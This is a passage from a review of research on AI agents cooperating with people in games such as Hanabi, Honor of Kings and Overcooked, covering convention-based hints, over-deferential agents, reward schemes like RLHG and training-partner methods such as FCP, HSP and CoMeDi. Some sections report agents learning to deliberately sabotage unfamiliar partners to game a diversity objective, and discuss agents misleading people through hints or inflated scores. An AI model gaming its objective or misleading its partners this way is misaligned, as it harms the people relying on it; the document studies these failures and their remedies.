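$$\text{convention gap}=\text{mean predicted failure}-\text{actual failure rate}$$

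In games between two people, cards failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal evidence predicted. The researchers also analysed 2,040 older games that people had played with three hand-written agents. Two, Full and Intentional, choose hints to get the person to take a particular action. The third, Outer, gives informative hints without taking into account how the person will interpret them.

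People took similar risks with all three agents. Based on the literal meaning of the hints, the cards they played had a 38–41% chance of failing. With Outer, 34.4% did fail, while the lowest failure rate with the other agents was 14.4%. Every hint was true, and no secret code was involved. The failure rate with Outer may have been higher because people treated its hints as advice about what to play when they were only facts. If so, an off-belief agent at level 1 could mislead people in the same way, since it also learns to treat hints as plain facts.

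Two people made over half of the human plays in those games, but the contrast with Outer also appeared when the researchers compared the same person's games with different agents. A more basic limit is that the measure can show that a partner's choices conveyed something beyond the literal facts, but not how much they conveyed, whether the player used that information, or what the player believed about their cards.

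Humans use strange codes too. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* finds that skilled human players sometimes hint one card to tell their partner to play another. When people played a card straight after a colour hint about a different card, the play failed 61.3 percentage points less often than the literal evidence predicted. For the most advanced off-belief agents, the difference was 13.7 points. The human players belong to a community that teaches its conventions, and a newcomer would find some of their hints about as baffling as BAD's. Whether a hint misleads someone depends on whether they know the convention, however natural it looks.

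These examples don't show learned deception, which would require that the person's false belief raise the team's reward and that training make the agent more likely to cause that belief as a result. The lie about the graphics processor meets the first condition in theory, but BAD's "red" hint does not. Siu and colleagues asked people whether they understood the agent's intentions, but not what they thought their own cards were, so the results can't show whether the agent learned to deceive them. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used Hanabi games between 94 people and human, rule-based and learned partners to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems, rather than whether it deceives.

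Researchers could test this directly by training an agent with simulated partners who take everything at face value, then having it play with people and asking those people at intervals what they believe. If a tactic regularly produced a false belief and a higher score, the researchers could explain the agent's policy to a second group of players. If the tactic then stopped working, it would have depended on deceiving people.

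## Can an agent defer to its partner too much?

Rewarding an agent when its partner does well, which is meant to stop it from ignoring people, can make it defer too much. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tried such a reward in Honor of Kings, an online game in which two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base. Their first attempt produced an agent that followed its partner around for the whole game, and the team won far less often.

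The researchers started with Wukong, an existing agent that had learned to win the game in all-agent teams. In one match, a player missed a "highlight" (killing several enemies in quick succession) because Wukong didn't come to help. In another, Wukong competed with the player for a monster that yields resources, and the player missed out on them. The researchers chose these matches as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happened, but one participant complained that Wukong teammates "frequently left me feeling isolated and undervalued".

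An agent can apparently leave people feeling unimportant, which looks like sidelining, even when the result depends a good deal on how well they play. In one test, a person and four Wukong agents played against four other Wukong agents and a program at the level of the top 1% of players. People in the top 1% won 52% of their matches, while people in the top 30% won 34%. This gap suggests that the human's actions mattered, because otherwise the two groups would have won about equally often.

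### Rewarding the partner's success

Gao and colleagues asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. A high MVP score, which rates a player's individual performance, got the most votes, ahead of winning. The rest of the top five were taking part in team fights, highlights and resources. The researchers then retrained Wukong to maximise

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[G+\alpha\, G^H\right]$$

where $G$ is the discounted total of the agent's original reward, $G^H$ is the same kind of total for the human's personal goals, and $\alpha$ sets how much those goals count. They used $\alpha=2$. The human's reward included 1 point for a kill or an assist, 2 for a highlight and −1 for dying. So this is no longer pure team reward, because it pays the agent extra for one player's success.

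During this training, a human model took the person's place in half of the games. The other half had all-agent teams, so that the agent would keep its original skills.

The researchers called the result HRE, for "human reward enhancement". They tested each agent over 10,000 games with the human model, which did better on all four personal goals with HRE than with Wukong. But HRE's win rate dropped sharply. The agent followed its partner everywhere to increase the partner's participation and highlights, and neglected the rest of the game.

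Gao and colleagues blame this on credit assignment between human and agent. A strong player gets plenty of kills without help. An agent standing nearby still receives the points for those kills, so training may reinforce standing nearby. The robot that received +1 without helping to lift the apple had the same problem.

### Rewarding only the improvement

Their solution, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain (RLHG), first estimates how well the human would do anyway. The researchers freeze Wukong, have it play with the human model, and train a network to predict the human's future reward from each situation. This prediction is the baseline, $V_H^{\pi_0,\pi_H}(s)$, where $\pi_0$ is Wukong's policy, $\pi_H$ is the human model's and $s$ is the current state. The *human gain* from an action $a$ is how much better than the baseline the human can expect to do if the agent takes that action:

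$$\Delta(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[G^H\mid s,a\right]-V_H^{\pi_0,\pi_H}(s)$$

A second network estimates $\hat\Delta(s)$, the average gain among only those actions that help. The agent's learning signal for the human's goals is then

$$\hat A_H(s,a)=\Delta(s,a)-\hat\Delta(s)$$

which training multiplies by $\alpha$ and adds to the usual signal for the agent's original reward. An action gets a positive signal only if it helps more than the average helpful action does.

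For example, suppose the human can expect 10 points when playing with Wukong, and the new agent is equally likely to take any of four actions (all the numbers are invented):

| Agent's action | Human's expected points | Gain | RLHG signal | HRE signal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cut off the enemy's escape | 13 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Scout ahead | 11 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Follow without helping | 10 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
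| Take the human's monster | 8 | −2 | −4 | −2.5 |

RLHG subtracts 2, the average gain of the two helpful actions, from every gain. HRE instead compares each action with the average of all four actions, which is 10.5 points.

RLHG discourages useless following, as intended. But HRE discourages it too, and every RLHG signal is exactly 1.5 lower than the corresponding HRE signal. Both agents learn by policy gradient, a method that makes actions with higher signals more likely. Subtracting the same amount from every action's signal in a given situation is known not to change the average direction of learning, because the probabilities must add up to one and the effects on the different actions cancel out. In theory, then, the two agents should learn the same thing, which is a problem for the explanation.

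Gao and colleagues also mention filtering out unhelpful actions, which would break the equivalence, but their pseudocode applies the filter only to the network that estimates the average gain. Practical details may explain the difference instead. The estimates are noisy, and common versions of the method limit the size of each update, so a constant shift can matter.

Whatever the reason, HRE's constant following looks like a failure of learning. In the simulated games, RLHG won only slightly less often than Wukong and beat HRE on most of the personal goals. A policy that was better on both counts was therefore available, and HRE missed it even though its training rewarded both. (Win rate isn't quite the same thing as the agent's original reward, so this isn't airtight.)

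The reward still determines how much an agent gives up for its partner. When the researchers increased $\alpha$, the human model did better on its personal goals and the team won less. With a very large $\alpha$, the team lost so often that the MVP score fell too. They also added a switch that lets the agent help its partner only when it estimates that the game is going well enough. With a stricter threshold, the team won more and the human model did worse on its personal goals.

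### Is it worth losing more often?

Gao and colleagues then tested RLHG with the 30 players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%. Each played 20 matches, some with four Wukong teammates and some with four RLHG teammates, without knowing which. The researchers slowed the agents' reactions to be closer to those of strong human players. They left out HRE because it won so rarely, so the test didn't measure how people would feel about an agent that followed them all game.

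| | Top 1%, Wukong | Top 1%, RLHG | Top 30%, Wukong | Top 30%, RLHG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Gaming experience (1–5) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Overall preference (1–5) | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

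The players clearly preferred RLHG. On both rating scales, 3 meant about as good as playing with human teammates. Both groups rated RLHG above 3, and the less skilled group rated Wukong below 3.

The drop in win rate is much less certain. If each win rate comes from 150 matches, half of what each group played, the overall win rate fell by 4.7 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from a fall of 12.5 points to a rise of 3.2. Thousands of simulated games also showed a small fall, so the drop is probably real, but 30 people are too few to estimate its size well.

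The trade looks like a success for these players, who had voted for a high MVP score and got one. Winning added a $2 bonus to the $5 they earned per match, so the lower win rate cost them only about 10 cents a match on average. However, the ratings may exaggerate RLHG's advantage, because the researchers told everyone beforehand that their agent teammates would help them achieve their individual goals. Wukong wasn't designed to do that, and people may have rated it lower because it didn't do what they had been told to expect.

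Players from the top 30% scored higher on all four personal goals with RLHG than top players did with Wukong, yet they won 30% of their matches, compared with 52% for the top players. RLHG raised the numbers that normally indicate skill without making the team nearly as strong as the top players' teams. A player who took their new MVP score as a sign of improvement would be wrong, and the agent would have misled them, although its training did not reward it for doing so.

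Each team also had only one person on it. If two people had shared a team, an agent that sacrificed some chance of winning to improve one player's MVP score would have made the other more likely to lose. Tencent, which makes the game and employed the researchers, benefits if players enjoy themselves and come back, but a teammate who wanted to win would not benefit from that sacrifice.

### What people like in a teammate

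The preference for RLHG fits a wider pattern in which the score is a poor guide to how much people like an artificial teammate. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* reports an experiment in which 241 people played Hanabi with various agents. The final score only weakly predicted how they felt about their partner, even though Hanabi gives players little else to go on. The researchers also found evidence that agents should avoid moves that look irrational, such as discarding a card known to be playable.

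McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, studied two impressions that people quickly form of each other. Warmth is roughly whether someone means well, and competence is whether they are good at what they are trying to do. The study used a game called Coins, which has no team reward. Two players of different colours walk around a room collecting coins, and each coin earns 1 point for whoever picks it up. But under the standard rules, if a player takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

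The researchers trained selfish agents, which took everything, and prosocial agents, which learned to leave the other player's coins alone. They made a clumsy version of each by replacing half of its actions with random ones. Across three studies, 501 people played with these agents. In the last study, 301 people each played a round with one agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Their impressions of the agent predicted this choice better than their scores did (a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.24 against 0.10). People who thought the agent was warm were more likely to play with it again.

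Competence made no significant difference to that choice, and in the first two studies it counted slightly against an agent. People preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the capable one, which makes sense in Coins because a selfish agent that plays well takes more of your coins. But in a game with a shared score, a partner's skill earns you points too, so this is no reason to think people want incompetent teammates in Overcooked or Honor of Kings.

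Some people noticed that the prosocial agents gave way a lot. One called their partner "almost too cautious in going after coins", and another admitted to taking an agent's coins "because it was easy", then feeling bad about it. McKee and colleagues found similar guilt quite often in comments about the prosocial agents. An agent that always gives way can evidently lead people to act in ways they don't much like.

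People also judge cooperation by more than obedience. The questionnaire in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* covers whether a partner could take or hand over the initiative, whether it reacted to guidance, and whether the player could influence how it did the task. When 94 students rated their Hanabi partners, their answers to these questions mostly rose and fell together, even though a partner that takes the lead could be harder to influence. On average, they gave human partners 4.1 out of 6, a rule-based program 3.7 and an agent trained by reinforcement learning 2.4.

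Part of this may be a halo effect, in which people who like a partner rate it highly on everything. The students also learned whether their partner was human before they filled in the questionnaire. And the learned agent had practised with the rule-based program, so it may have been an especially bad partner for people. Still, an agent that only followed its partner would presumably get low ratings for initiative.

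The students' ratings of their own contribution and support hardly changed across partners, ranging from 4.5 to 4.7, perhaps because Hanabi forces both players to take part. Still, this is a reason not to rely on people's own accounts to find out whether an agent left them enough to do.

### When to insist and when to give way

An agent that takes the initiative will sometimes choose a different approach from its partner's. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis et al., 2017) models this situation for robots that work with people. In its example, a person and a robot are moving a table together and can turn it clockwise or counter-clockwise. If they disagree, the person may switch to the robot's way at the next step, with a probability that depends on the person's *adaptability*. A person with an adaptability of 1 switches almost surely, and a person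 with an adaptability of 0 never does.

The model also assumes that people have a short memory. According to *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), they base their decisions on the last few interactions, not the whole history, because they rarely have the time or mental capacity to consider all of it. A robot therefore has to act consistently for only a few steps to show which way it prefers.

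An invented example shows why neither always following nor always insisting works well. Suppose the robot's way earns 20 points, the person's way earns 10, and each step of disagreement loses 1 point. Suppose also that half of all people have an adaptability of 0.5, so they switch to the robot's way after two steps on average, and the other half never switch.

A robot that always follows gets 10 points with everyone. A robot that always insists gets 18 with adaptable people, but it never gets the table through the door with the rest, so it averages at most 9 even before we subtract the cost of the standoff. A third robot insists for two steps and then gives way if the person hasn't switched. With adaptable people it averages

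$$\tfrac12\times19+\tfrac14\times18+\tfrac14\times8=16$$

points, and with the others it gets 8, for an overall average of 12. It beats the robot that always follows as long as more than a quarter of people are adaptable.

Judged by the score, a robot that always follows its partner is too accommodating. With adaptable people, it earns 8 points fewer on average than a robot that insists. But this assumes that the robot knows the better way and that the score includes everything the person cares about. Someone with a sore shoulder might have a good reason to turn the table the other way. Adaptability also doesn't measure agreement, because people count as adaptable in the model whether they switch because they see that the robot is right or because they are tired of pulling against it.

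### Whose choice is it?

Deference is a fault when the agent follows what its partner does without considering what they want. HRE deferred to where its partner was standing, but standing there didn't mean the partner wanted company. The agent with the soup makes the same mistake when it backs out of a narrow passage because it treats a step towards it as a demand to move. In both cases, the person may end up worse off by their own standards.

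An agent can also be wrong to defer when its partner lacks relevant information. For example, a partner who wants points might make onion soup without knowing that tomato soup is worth double. The agent should show them the better option if it can, and perhaps resist their choice for a step or two, like the third robot.

If the person knows about the tomatoes and wants to make onion soup anyway, they have chosen to accept the lower score. The same goes for someone who wants to practise plating soups, or who would rather have a high MVP score than another win. An agent that overrules them because the team reward counts only soups or wins has mistaken the reward for the person's aim. If the choice also sets back somebody else, such as a second human teammate, that person should have a say too.

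These people can look identical to an agent. When a player walks towards the onions, the agent can't tell from that alone whether the player is badly informed or just prefers onions. Training with partners who have unusual preferences might help an agent allow for both possibilities, but letting people say what they want is simpler. Gao and colleagues' threshold for when to help could easily become a setting that players control.

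Their participants never had that choice, and nobody told them that the more helpful teammates might win less often. A follow-up study could tell players that RLHG wins about one fewer match in every twenty, then let them pick their teammates for the next match, as McKee and colleagues let people choose whether to keep their partner. It should also test teams with two people, because they might not pick the same agents.

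## Which training partners reduce the problem?

An agent's training partners affect whether it learns to work alone, so most attempts to make agents work better with people keep the team reward and change who the agents train with.

### Partners of different skill

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which most later methods build on or compare themselves with. It has two stages. In the first, the researchers train 32 agents by self-play. The agents differ only in the random numbers their networks start from, but that is enough for them to settle on different conventions, such as which way to walk round a ring. The researchers save each agent three times: before training, when it earns about half its final reward, and at the end. In the second stage, they train a new agent to do as well as possible,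 on average, with all 96 saved partners:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{96}\sum_{k=1}^{32}\sum_{c=1}^{3}J\big(\pi,\pi_k^{(c)}\big)$$

Here $\pi_k^{(c)}$ is agent $k$ as saved at point $c$. The saved partners no longer learn, so only the new agent adapts. Its network has a memory, so it can respond to what a partner did earlier in the game.

To test the method, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents and kitchens. After every second game, they compared their last two partners. Teams with the FCP agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a human model (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred the FCP agent to all three, though the preference over the agent trained with a human model was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047).

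The FCP agent did much better because it also trained with unskilled partners. In 540-timestep games with a clone of human play, its team averaged 10.6 soups, compared with 4.7 for a version that trained only with the 32 finished partners. With an untrained partner, which behaves more or less at random, the FCP agent's team averaged 8.6 soups and the other version's team averaged 1.0.

This improves the team's score but may not give the human a larger role. The FCP agent delivered 81% as many soups with a nearly useless partner as with the human clone, so it had learned to work largely by itself. It may still share the work with a capable person, but it loses little if it doesn't. Paleja and colleagues suspected that FCP's untrained partners teach it to do everything alone. These results are consistent with that suspicion but don't confirm it, because the comparison also removed the half-trained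 partners and nobody counted handoffs.

Strouse and colleagues found that the FCP agent spent 35% of its time moving, more than its rivals in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, and they take this as a sign that it collided less. It also used both pots about equally, as people do, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one. But an agent that does all the fetching itself will also move a lot and use both pots, so these measures don't show whether the FCP agent shared the work with its partner. One participant preferred partners that would accept tomatoes and plates from them to those that only worked by themselves. Biswas and colleagues later found that FCP agents mostly ignored such handoffs in Counter Circuit.

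Two later methods build the partner population differently. In its first stage, Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) rewards the partners for making more varied choices in the same situation. COLE adds agents one at a time and trains each new one mostly with existing agents that are hard to cooperate with. Agents trained with either method score well, but they were also among those that ignored most of the items people put on the counter.

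### Partners who want something else

These partners vary, but they are all trained on the same reward. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, show what can happen when a person's goals differ from that reward. In a kitchen called Distant Tomato, players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are further away. Every partner in the FCP population learned to make only onion soup, so the final agent did too. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent added onions to it and produced a worthless mixture.

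Their alternative, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), gives some training partners private preferences. The researchers list events that can happen in the kitchen, such as picking up a tomato or serving a soup, and give each partner a reward

$$R_w(s,a_1,a_2)=w\cdot\phi(s,a_1,a_2)$$

where $\phi$ records which events have just happened and $w$ is a list of random weights. A partner with a large positive weight on tomatoes and a negative one on onions will make tomato soup even when onion soup earns the team more. Each of these partners trains alongside a teammate that wants ordinary points. The researchers then discard partners that behave too much alike, mix the rest with an equal number of MEP partners for a total of 36, and train the final agent with all of them.

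The final agent still maximises the ordinary score. It helps with tomato soup only because that earns the most points with a partner who insists on tomatoes. If a person wanted something worth no points, such as arranging dishes on the counters, the agent would learn to keep cooking and work around them.

With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pots, HSP scored 278, while FCP, MEP and a third method, TrajDiv, scored between 16 and 23. Yu and colleagues then tested the agents with 60 volunteers in five groups, one per kitchen. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by how much they helped, then tried to score as highly as possible. They ranked HSP first. In Distant Tomato, HSP correctly added an average of 1.41 tomatoes to pots that already held some, which the other agents never did. It also added the wrong ingredient about half as often as the others.

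Scores improved in only some kitchens. In Many Orders, which has three pots, teams with HSP averaged 383 points, compared with 317 to 324 for teams with the other three methods, partly because HSP made more use of the middle pot, which the other agents neglected. In Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, all four methods did about equally well.

In Counter Circuit, the researchers also counted how often the human and the agent successfully passed onions across the counter. HSP teams did so most often and had the highest score. This is the most direct evidence that changing the training partners can make an agent share more of the work with a person. A plausible reason is that a training partner with its own reward for putting onions on counters gives the agent plenty of practice at picking them up.

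This is harder to reconcile with the study by Biswas and colleagues, in which HSP left most of the human's items untaken in Counter Circuit and scored zero with a scripted partner that kept trying to cooperate. When Yu and colleagues paired HSP with a script that kept putting onions on the counters, it scored 108, against 64 for FCP. Part of the conflict disappears if HSP passes onions more often than FCP but still not very often. The rest may come from differences between the scripts or between the agents each group trained. Differences between trained agents can be large. The FCP agent that Yu and colleagues retrained for their comparison scored about 94 with the standard human models in Counter Circuit, where the best published result for any method had been about 55.

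For any person who always responds to the same situation in the same way, there is provably some hidden reward that makes their way of playing one side of an equilibrium. Preferences can therefore, in principle, represent any such person. The proof does not cover people who learn during the game, and they are the ones who end up adapting to an inflexible agent.

### Generating partners and recognising them

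A population of 36 or 96 partners will still miss most of the ways people play. To cover more of them, GAMMA, a method from 2024, creates new partners with a variational autoencoder, a generative model made of two networks. One network compresses a stretch of a partner's play into a short list of numbers, and the other uses that list and the current situation to predict the partner's next action. After training, researchers can give the second network new lists of numbers to produce partners that behave somewhat like several members of the original population. The final agent trains with these new partners.

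TALENTS, which *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes in full, starts with the same kind of model but also tries to work out what sort of partner it has. It groups the lists of numbers into clusters, each standing for a type of partner. During training, the agent is told which type it is playing with and learns a separate adjustment to its own choices for each. With a new person, it has to infer the type. Before each step, every cluster predicts the person's next action, and the agent then raises the weight of the clusters that predicted well:

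$$\tilde w_c\propto w_c\,p_c(a)^{\eta},\qquad w_c^{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

$w_c$ is the weight of cluster $c$, $p_c(a)$ is the probability it gave to the action the person took, $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change, and $K$ is the number of clusters. The second step gives every cluster a small share, $\alpha/K$, so that none drops out.

That small share matters when people change their minds. Suppose there are two types, one that fetches onions and one that serves soup. Each gives its own typical action a probability of 0.6 and the other's 0.1 (invented numbers, with $\eta=1$). After ten serving actions, an agent without the second step needs eleven fetching actions before it considers the fetching type more likely. An agent with the second step and $\alpha=0.1$ needs two. The researchers tested this by swapping the partner for a different one halfway through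 a game. The version without the second step did not detect the change, and its score fell in the second half.

In the human study, each person played one kitchen with three agents: TALENTS, GAMMA and an ordinary best response to the population. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both. People also rated it above the ordinary best response for fluency and trust, but the reported tests don't cover workload, the rating most relevant to who was adapting. The study recruited 119 people, but the researchers removed inactive players and people who failed attention checks. The degrees of freedom imply that about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and about 64 in the analysis of ratings.

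The Forced Coordination results suggest that varied training partners help only up to a point. With simulated partners in that kitchen, both TALENTS and GAMMA did worse than the ordinary best response in every comparison. When all three learned from an FCP population, for example, TALENTS scored 34, GAMMA 38 and the best response 56. The researchers blame incompetent partners, with whom an agent in this kitchen rarely scores and so learns little. TALENTS made this worse by choosing difficult partners more often. An agent with a useless partner in Counter Circuit learns to work alone, which is impossible in Forced Coordination.

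### When agents learn to sabotage strangers

Researchers can train for variety directly by rewarding a new agent for scoring well with a copy of itself and penalising it for scoring well with the agents they already have. If the new agent can't cooperate with any of them, it has presumably found a different way to play.

The new agent can satisfy this objective more easily by deliberately playing badly with the old agent than by learning a new way to make soup. Suppose the two agents play in much the same way, so the new one scores 160 with its copy and 150 with the old one, a difference of only 10. The new agent could instead begin each game by putting a plate in an odd place. Its copy picks the plate up, which lowers the pair's score by perhaps 2 points. The old agent leaves the plate where it is, so the new agent does no cooking for the rest of the game. The new agent now scores 158 with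 its copy and 0 with the old agent, a difference of 158.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) calls the opening move a handshake. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) reports the same behavior in the card game Hanabi, where agents recognized that they were playing with a stranger and then deliberately played unplayable cards. This sabotage barely lowers their scores in self-play, because an agent and its copy never get into the situations that trigger it.

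This failure differs from sidelining but could easily lead to it. If such agents join a training population, the final agent will learn that many partners stop cooperating for no visible reason, so preparing to work alone becomes a sensible response.

Both groups solve the problem by hiding from the agent whether it should cooperate. In ADVERSITY, the method from Cui and colleagues, the training program chooses the next partner at random on every turn, and reverses the reward only when it chooses the old agent rather than the copy. It also draws a new set of hidden cards that would explain the game so far if the chosen partner had been playing all along. The agent therefore can't tell from past moves whether the next points will count for or against it. This produced skilled Hanabi agents with distinct styles, intended mainly as partners for testing other agents. However, the method works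 by reinterpreting hidden information, and there is none in a kitchen where both players see everything.

Sarkar and colleagues therefore use *mixed play*. A practice game begins with a random mixture of actions from the copy and the old agent, then switches to the copy without warning, and from that point the agent earns ordinary points. If the plate is still in the odd place, the partner may nevertheless be the copy, and refusing to cook would lose points. Their full method, CoMeDi, trains each new agent $\pi_n$ to maximise

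$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\alpha J(\pi_n,\pi^*)+\beta J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the existing agent it gets on with best, $J_M$ is the score from mixed play, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the last two terms count.

A small game shows the effect of $\beta$. Two players stand on a line of five positions, must both move on every turn, and score by landing on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. Without mixed play, a player stepped off the line in 16% of the new agent's games with the old one. With $\beta=0.5$, this never happened, and the new agent scored a perfect 2.0 with a copy of itself. With $\beta=1$, the new agent overcorrected and played exactly like the old agent in 24% of their games.

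The researchers then trained agents to imitate each of these sets of partners while also playing well with copies of themselves, and 25 people played Overcooked with them. In Coordination Ring, CoMeDi scored 3.68, compared with 2.48 for the version without mixed play and 2.08 for plain self-play. It also scored higher than an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25, but that result is fairly fragile with so few people (p = 0.045).

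Besides removing the sabotage, CoMeDi may also have done better because mixed play gives agents practice in the awkward situations that arise when two partners follow different conventions. Of the 25 people, 20 mostly followed the first convention in CoMeDi's set, which came from ordinary self-play, so the other conventions can't have been much use to them as conventions.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) offers a later remedy. Its method allows an agent to fail with other partners only if the agent's policy is a best response to at least one possible partner. It enforces this by training the agent only to score well with a special partner, called the manipulator. The manipulator adjusts its own play so that the agent learns a policy that is incompatible with the other partners. The method discards the manipulator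 after training.

Taken literally, the rule still allows an agent with a handshake. Such an agent is a best response to its own copy, since the two never reach the point where it would stop cooking. Lauffer and colleagues deal with this in practice by also giving each agent a little ordinary training with the partners it is supposed to be incompatible with. The rule also doesn't forbid sidelining. In Counter Circuit, working alone is a best response to a partner who never works out what to do, so an agent that ignores everybody would satisfy the rule.

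### More partners or more situations?

If CoMeDi's advantage came from practice in awkward situations, perhaps agents don't need varied partners at all. *OvercookedV2*, by Gessler and colleagues, is the best evidence for this. Its agents trained only with copies of themselves, but they started from situations that mismatched pairs had created, which more than doubled their score with unfamiliar partners in Counter Circuit. The study also introduced kitchens with hidden information, where experience of more situations isn't enough.

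Jha and colleagues took the idea further in 2025 with cross-environment cooperation (CEC), which trains one agent by self-play in a huge number of randomly generated kitchens. If $m$ is a kitchen drawn from the generator and $S$ is the score, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[S(\pi,\pi;m)\big]$$

When the positions of the pots vary in a cooking game, an agent can't memorise a route. It has to learn something more general about cooking beside another player, and this also helped it work with human partners.

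*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* shows a limit of training on different maps, using a simpler task in which two agents score only if they meet at the same one of two goals. FCP agents failed when the researchers moved the goals to new locations. CEC agents handled the new locations but did much worse with a new partner. Each had learned its own way of choosing between the goals, and experience with different maps cannot teach an agent which goal a stranger will prefer.

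The paper's own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), varies both the partners and the kitchens. It trains six partners across many kitchens, saves copies of each at three skill levels, as FCP does, and then trains the final agent with all of them across the same kitchens. Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination without much success. CECP adds a second task, predicting the kitchen's next state, which the agent can do well only by anticipating what its partner will do next.

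The 73 people who tried the six agents scored highest with CECP in both Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, although it had never trained in either kitchen. They also rated it the most adaptable and the least likely to get in their way.

CECP's behaviour depended on its partner, at least in simulation. In one Coordination Ring situation, it holds an onion and can choose between a nearby pot that needs two more onions and a farther pot that needs one. With a well-trained partner, it tends to use the nearer pot and leave the partner to complete it. With a poorly trained partner, it walks to the farther pot and makes sure of one soup. This is a small example of the conditional cooperation that earns the most points in theory. The researchers could also read an estimate of the partner's skill from the agent's network, and for human players this loosely matched their self-reported experience.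 They don't show that the agent left more of the work to the better players.

CECP's partners weren't unusually varied, either. One measure of variety is how much partners' actions differ in the same situation, though it also counts trivial differences, such as two routes to the same pot. CECP's partners averaged 0.30 on this measure, about the same as FCP's 0.31 and well below CoMeDi's 0.43, yet CECP did better than both with people. Variety among partners therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the study doesn't separate the effects of varied kitchens, varied partners and prediction on the scores with people.

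*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* gets some of the same benefit without building new kitchens. Its method, State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), picks a situation that has come up in training and penalises a partner for getting close to it:

$$\tilde R=R-\alpha\,\frac{1}{\lVert s-\tilde s\rVert+\epsilon}$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $\tilde s$ is the blocked one, $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the blocked state involves standing in a certain aisle, the partner has to find another way round. The final agent gets no such penalty. It trains half the time with its copy and half with partners that are avoiding a blocked state. As training goes on, the program becomes less likely to block states that the task requires, such as picking up a dish, because blocking them would produce useless partners.

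In a game where four agents must each reach a different destination, there are 24 ways to assign the destinations. Self-play agents scored 990 with their copies but 77 with separately trained agents, compared with 236 for FCP and 957 for SBC. In Counter Circuit, SBC scored 168 with separately trained agents, compared with 107 for FCP and 52 for CEC. This comparison may be unfair to CEC if it had never trained in that kitchen, as was the case in the CECP study.

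SBC also scored higher than plain self-play when each was paired with its own copy (246 points against 158 in Counter Circuit), and this result is more relevant to sidelining. Both agents maximised the same team reward, so the self-play agents had missed a plan worth about four more soups. That plan may have been to pass onions across the counter, which would be good evidence that the self-play agents had failed to learn to cooperate. It could equally have been for each cook to work alone and keep out of the other's way. The researchers plot where the agents walked but don't count what they passed.

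With 40 human partners, SBC had the highest average score in all five original kitchens, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for smooth coordination. The researchers tuned its settings separately for each kitchen, which may account for some of its lead.

### What the studies measured

The human studies are strong evidence that changing the training partners, the situations or both leads to higher scores than plain self-play. They are much weaker evidence about which of the newer methods is best. Each new method does best in the paper that introduces it, usually against versions of the other methods that the same researchers trained. The ranking of the older methods also varies between studies. In Counter Circuit, MEP beat FCP when Yu and colleagues tested them with human models, but lost to it when the SBC researchers tested them with separately trained agents.

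Evidence of less sidelining is much scarcer. Only the HSP study counted handoffs with people and found more of them with HSP than with FCP, MEP or TrajDiv, and it did so in one kitchen with about a dozen people. A later count by Biswas and colleagues suggests that the HSP agent still ignored most of what people offered it. HSP's success with tomato soup is a separate result with better support, because the researchers recorded what the agent put in the pot. For the other methods, people's ratings and collision counts show that the agents were more pleasant to work with, but not that they shared more of the work.

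| Method | What training varies | Human participants | Score with people | How the work was shared |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| FCP, Strouse and colleagues | Partners' habits and skill | 114 | Above self-play, population play and human-model training | Movement and pot use only |
| HSP, Yu and colleagues | Partners' preferences | 60, in five groups | Higher in Counter Circuit and Many Orders, similar in two others | More onion passing than FCP, MEP and TrajDiv |
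| FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE, retested by Biswas and colleagues | Various | 31 | Barely related to cooperation in Counter Circuit | 70–98% of the human's items untaken there |
| CoMeDi, Sarkar and colleagues | Partners' conventions | 25 | 3.68, against 2.08 for self-play | Not measured |
| TALENTS | Generated types of partner | 119 recruited | Above GAMMA and a population best response | Workload questionnaire only |
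| *OvercookedV2* | Starting situations | None | Not tested | Not measured |
| SBC | States that partners avoid | 40 | Highest in all five kitchens | Collisions per delivery only |
| CECP | Partners and kitchens | 73 | Highest in both kitchens tested | Ratings of adaptation and interference only |

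## Which changes to the reward help?

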